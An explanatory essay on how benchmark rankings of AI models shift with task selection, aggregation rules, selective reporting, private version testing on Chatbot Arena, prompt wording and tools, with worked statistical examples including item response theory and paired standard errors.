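Changing the tasks in a benchmark can change which model ranks first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks that ranks models by their average, and recalculated the ranking for every possible selection of tasks. The 70 ways of choosing four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of those 70 selections disagreed with one another on the top three places.

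Many of those models were variants of one design, so their scores were probably close and small differences could change the order. But the team found similar instability elsewhere. On a set of 19 image tasks, a different model came first on everyday photographs, on specialist images and on tasks about a scene's structure. On Long Range Arena, which tests how models handle long inputs, the overall leader did not come first on any of the five tasks.

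*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) looked for small sets of tasks that rank agents in the same order as the full benchmark. Random sets did fairly well on average, but in the worst case the rank correlation was −0.19, slightly closer to a reversed ranking than to the correct one. Tasks of medium difficulty worked better, with a worst-case correlation of 0.56. That makes sense, because a task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't separate them.

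### Tests as voters

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a set of tests to an election in which each test votes on the models. Some benchmarks rank models by their average score. Others, such as Stanford's HELM, use only the order of the models on each test and rank each model by how often it beats the others.

Using only the models' order creates an odd problem. In one example, three models are compared on nine tests, and then a fourth model, S, is added.

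| Number of tests | Order of P, Q and R | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

At first P and Q tie, with ten wins each over the other models. After S is added, Q leads P by 19 wins to 16, although P, Q and R are in the same order on each test as before. (The paper prints 17 for P, which doesn't affect the order.) Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, implies that no rule based only on orderings can always prevent a new model from changing the order of the others, unless one test decides the whole ranking or the rule sometimes contradicts an order that is the same on every test.

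Adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages, but averages give more weight to tests with widely spread scores. If a fifth of the answers in the fourth test's answer key were random, Y's lead over X on that test would shrink from 15 points to 12, and X would move ahead overall by a quarter of a point. Y would still be better on the fourth test, but that test would count for less in the average.

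Zhang and Hardt searched for the random errors that would change each benchmark's ranking most. On SuperGLUE, where the tasks rank models similarly, the worst errors they found reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. On the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard, the worst errors reversed 54%. Across seven benchmarks, the more the tasks' rankings of the models differed, the easier it was to change the overall ranking.

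These are worst cases, and some involve randomising nearly all of a test's answers, which amounts to dropping the test. When at least half of each test's answers had to stay intact, the errors still reversed the order of 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The ranking from a varied benchmark therefore depends more on how much each test counts. A benchmark of similar tests gives a more stable ranking but measures a narrower range of abilities.

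### How a test reaches the scoreboard

Selection begins when researchers decide which benchmarks to build. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. The choice of task can also favour one kind of model. In GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, seven of the nine tasks are about the relationship between two pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues say this suits transformers, and suggest that other, equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged different designs. Once a benchmark is popular, reviewers ask for results on it whether or not it suits the method.

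Developers then choose which benchmarks to tune for. In the BETR experiments, a model trained on text resembling ten standard benchmarks did better on those ten and worse on 39 others.

Companies also choose which results to report. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 gave its score on an internal programming test as 73.1%, compared with 68.5% for the previous model, but included no scores for other companies' models. Anthropic likewise compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its predecessor on an internal test. Such scores may be accurate, but outsiders can't check them or use them to compare companies.

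Finally, evaluators retire tests on which the best systems all do well. This keeps a leaderboard informative but changes what it represents. Suppose two systems each score 98% on nine kinds of office work, but on a tenth kind one scores 60% and the other 75%. After evaluators retire the nine easy tests, the leaderboard shows a 15-point gap. For an office that needs all ten kinds of work equally, the gap in average score is 1.5 points.

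### Testing many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators turn these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which one model's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

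Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million of these contests. They found that some developers were entering several unnamed versions of a model and publishing only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.)

To find out how much this could help, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap, but a developer who published only the higher score would still gain four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

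The usual gain from testing many versions is disputed. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, though their paper's summary gives about 100 points for ten. LMArena, which operates the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. In its own analysis, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

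*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, points out that the simulation mixes two effects. A developer may publish a version because its score was lucky or because it is better. New votes correct for luck. According to the note, one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best version.

LMArena is right about luck if the model collects enough new votes. But "better" here means better liked by the Arena's voters, and a developer that tests 27 versions can fit its model to their taste more closely than one that tests only one. Google and OpenAI also each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, which could be useful for training. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning examples from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a set of Arena-style prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that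 a language model judged those answers, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

Meta's Llama 4 entry in the Arena is a clearer case. The Arena's operators said in April 2025 that Meta should have disclosed more clearly that it had customised this version to appeal to people (quoted in Willison, 2025). They also added the publicly available version to the Arena.

LMArena says any developer may test several versions of a model. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, LMArena planned to label the published model's score "provisional" until that model collected 2,000 new votes. This deals with lucky scores but leaves the other versions' scores secret. Willison had criticised LMArena's first reply for ignoring that secrecy, and Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently.

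### Choosing tests after seeing the results

Suppose two equally good systems take ten tests, and the gap between their scores on each test varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. If one developer reports only its five most favourable results, its system will appear to lead by about 3 points on average. Repeating those five tests with new questions would make the lead disappear.

Repeating the tests doesn't correct for the choice of benchmarks when the systems have different strengths. A table containing only the first two tests gives X a 7.5-point lead over Y. New questions of the same kinds would confirm that lead, but it doesn't represent all four tests.

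An evaluator can prevent this kind of selection by choosing the tests and their weights before seeing any results, then publishing every score. That doesn't make the tests representative. Someone who knows from earlier models that one company is strong in mathematics can still favour it by planning more mathematics tests. Developers can also prepare for tests announced in advance, and the tests may leak or saturate.

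It also helps to publish how the ranking changes when each test is left out in turn. For X and Y, Y leads in two of the four cases, X leads in one, and they tie in the other, so neither has a secure lead.

### One number for ability

Averages also become misleading when systems take different tests, since 60% on a hard test may be more impressive than 80% on an easy one. Education researchers developed item response theory to compare students who sat different exams. In a common version, the chance that a student answers a question correctly is

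P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the student's ability, D is the question's difficulty, and α is the slope, which controls how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this formula to whole benchmarks, replacing the chance of a correct answer with the expected score. It covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A statistical program estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using models tested on several benchmarks to put the rest on the same scale. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

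Suppose two models each score 60%, one on a benchmark of difficulty 130 and the other on a benchmark of difficulty 150, both with a slope of 0.1. Solving the formula for C gives C = D + ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1, so the model tested on the harder benchmark has an ability of about 154, 20 points higher than the other model's 134.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4.

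| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models near this level more sharply, but it soon stops separating models that are much stronger or weaker.

The formula gives each model a single ability, which implies that the abler of two models should do better on every benchmark, apart from noise. X and Y break that rule, since each leads on two tests, and real models can break it too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. These gaps are small, so some of the reversal could be chance. Epoch AI also warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low index score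 even if it is very capable in its own field.

Missing scores distort an item response theory estimate less than a plain average. If X skips the fourth test, its average rises from 62.5 to 70. The item response theory estimate accounts for difficulty, so it doesn't rise just because the skipped test was hard. But it is still based on the three tests on which X did well, so it will probably overestimate how X would have done on the fourth. Scores missing at random only make the estimate less certain, but it becomes biased if developers withhold their bad results.

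Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjustment, since scores near the extremes carry little information about ability. It also tends to test the leading models first, so its data on smaller ones is patchier. The index can't correct for tuning either, so if a developer trains for many of the 41 benchmarks, the formula counts the gain as ability.

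### A tie on the index, a gap at work

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index. Epoch AI also gave them tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). All six models tested fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on every task.

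A month earlier, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had tied for the lead on these tasks at 65%. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, Fable's update made it much better at this work and Astra's didn't. The tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, which many benchmarks don't, and this may be why the gap didn't show up in the index. But the tasks all come from one research organisation, so they don't show that Fable is better at office work in general.

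Another benchmark of professional work put Astra first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. They left out industries such as government and real estate to track the fields where they expect leading models to matter most. Although Astra ranked first overall, they judged it to be bad at software engineering. Both benchmarks may be sound, but a company choosing between the two models would need to know which benchmark's tasks are more like its own.

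### What 445 benchmarks measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts.

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
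| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested. Two benchmarks of "reasoning" may rank models differently because their creators define the word differently.

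Tests can also measure skills that nobody intended to test. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model that misplaces a bracket may score below one that reasons less well but formats correctly. The choice of questions also limits what a score shows. The AIME maths competition doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers, and a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

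Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

- Define the ability precisely, and measure its parts separately.
- Keep unrelated skills, such as formatting, from affecting the score.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task.
- Explain the limitations of any reused data.
- Check for contamination and hold some questions back.
- Use statistics to compare models.
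- Analyse the mistakes models make.
- Justify the test's relevance to the ability and to real use.

They applied this checklist to GSM8K and judged the benchmark a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores. They were more cautious about treating it as a test of general logical reasoning.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out most of the internal tests that companies quote at launches. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. However, the shortage of statistical comparisons is too large to be explained by disagreement between reviewers.

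### Comparing answers question by question

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and one scores 80% and the other 77%. If we treat the scores as independent, the 3-point gap has a standard error of 1.8 points and could easily be chance. But both models find many of the same questions easy or hard, and a paired comparison takes advantage of this. For each question i, it calculates

dᵢ = first model's score − second model's score

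The gap between two models is the average difference between their scores on each question. Its standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. If only the first model is right on 50 questions, only the second is right on 20, and they do equally well on the other 930, the gap is 3 points and the standard error is 0.83 points. The gap is then 3.6 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real difference on questions like these.

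A paired comparison needs each model's result on every question, but leaderboards often show only totals. Publishing the results for each question would let outsiders check a claimed lead without rerunning the models.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. If ten questions are about the same passage, a model that misreads it may get several wrong. With m questions per passage and a correlation of ρ between the differences within a passage, the standard error grows by a factor of

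√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises by a factor of 1.9, from 0.83 to 1.6 points, and the 3-point gap is no longer clearly more than chance. Evaluators can avoid assuming a correlation by using clustered standard errors, calculated from each passage's total difference.

The same reasoning applies to whole benchmarks. Y leads X by an average of 0.5 points over four tests, but the gaps on individual tests range from 15 points in Y's favour to 10 in X's. If the four are a random sample of the tests we care about, the standard error of the average is about 5.4 points. Adding more kinds of test would reduce this error much more than adding thousands of questions to each existing test. Real benchmarks aren't chosen at random, so the true uncertainty may be even larger.

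### Equal effort with prompts and tools

A model's score also depends on how the tester words the instructions. *State of What Art?* (2024), a paper that calls for testing models with several prompts, uses 29 BIG-bench tasks that each come with only one set of instructions. The invented example below compares two models on a test with five wordings of its instructions.

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average | Best |
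|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 72% | 71% | 50% | 69% | 66.4% | 72% |
| Second | 66% | 67% | 68% | 66% | 67% | 66.8% | 68% |

A tester who uses only the fourth wording will find the second model 16 points ahead. The average score matters more if many people will write their own requests, while the best score matters more to a company that can refine one prompt before launching a product. The company should choose the wording on separate practice questions, because the best of five scores on the test itself may be high partly by luck.

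A comparison of two models is fairer when the tester puts equal effort into each, with the same number of attempts to find a good prompt, the same practice questions and the same budget. Using the same prompt for both can be unfair, because the tester may have developed it on one of them.

Testers need to take similar care with tools, since the order of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the supporting software. MindStudio, which sells AI software, points out that OpenAI's launch chart compared GPT-6 Astra's score on that test with older models' scores from less favourable conditions. A tester can compare the models by giving all systems the same tools, or compare the products by letting each system use its developer's own tools, but a chart that mixes the two methods is not a sound comparison of either models or products.

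### Rankings instead of scores

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the voting study, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He says they have still driven progress because rankings can be reliable even when scores are not. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set, accuracy fell but the models stayed in nearly the same order, so a researcher who had used the old test to choose between two designs would usually have chosen correctly. Zhang and Hardt also found that ImageNet's ranking barely changed when they added a lot of random error to the answers.

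The argument is strongest for ImageNet because the models were trained on the same data and did a single task. Language models are trained on different data, and their ranking can change from one benchmark to the next. Preparing the models equally only partly fixes this, especially among models of similar size.

A ranking also leaves out the size of the gaps. The top system may lead by 10 points or by a tenth of a point, and readers need the scores and their standard errors to know which. Someone deciding whether to use any system at all needs an absolute standard as well. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 clearly beat GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's work tasks, but it didn't do any of them as well as Epoch AI expects of its employees.
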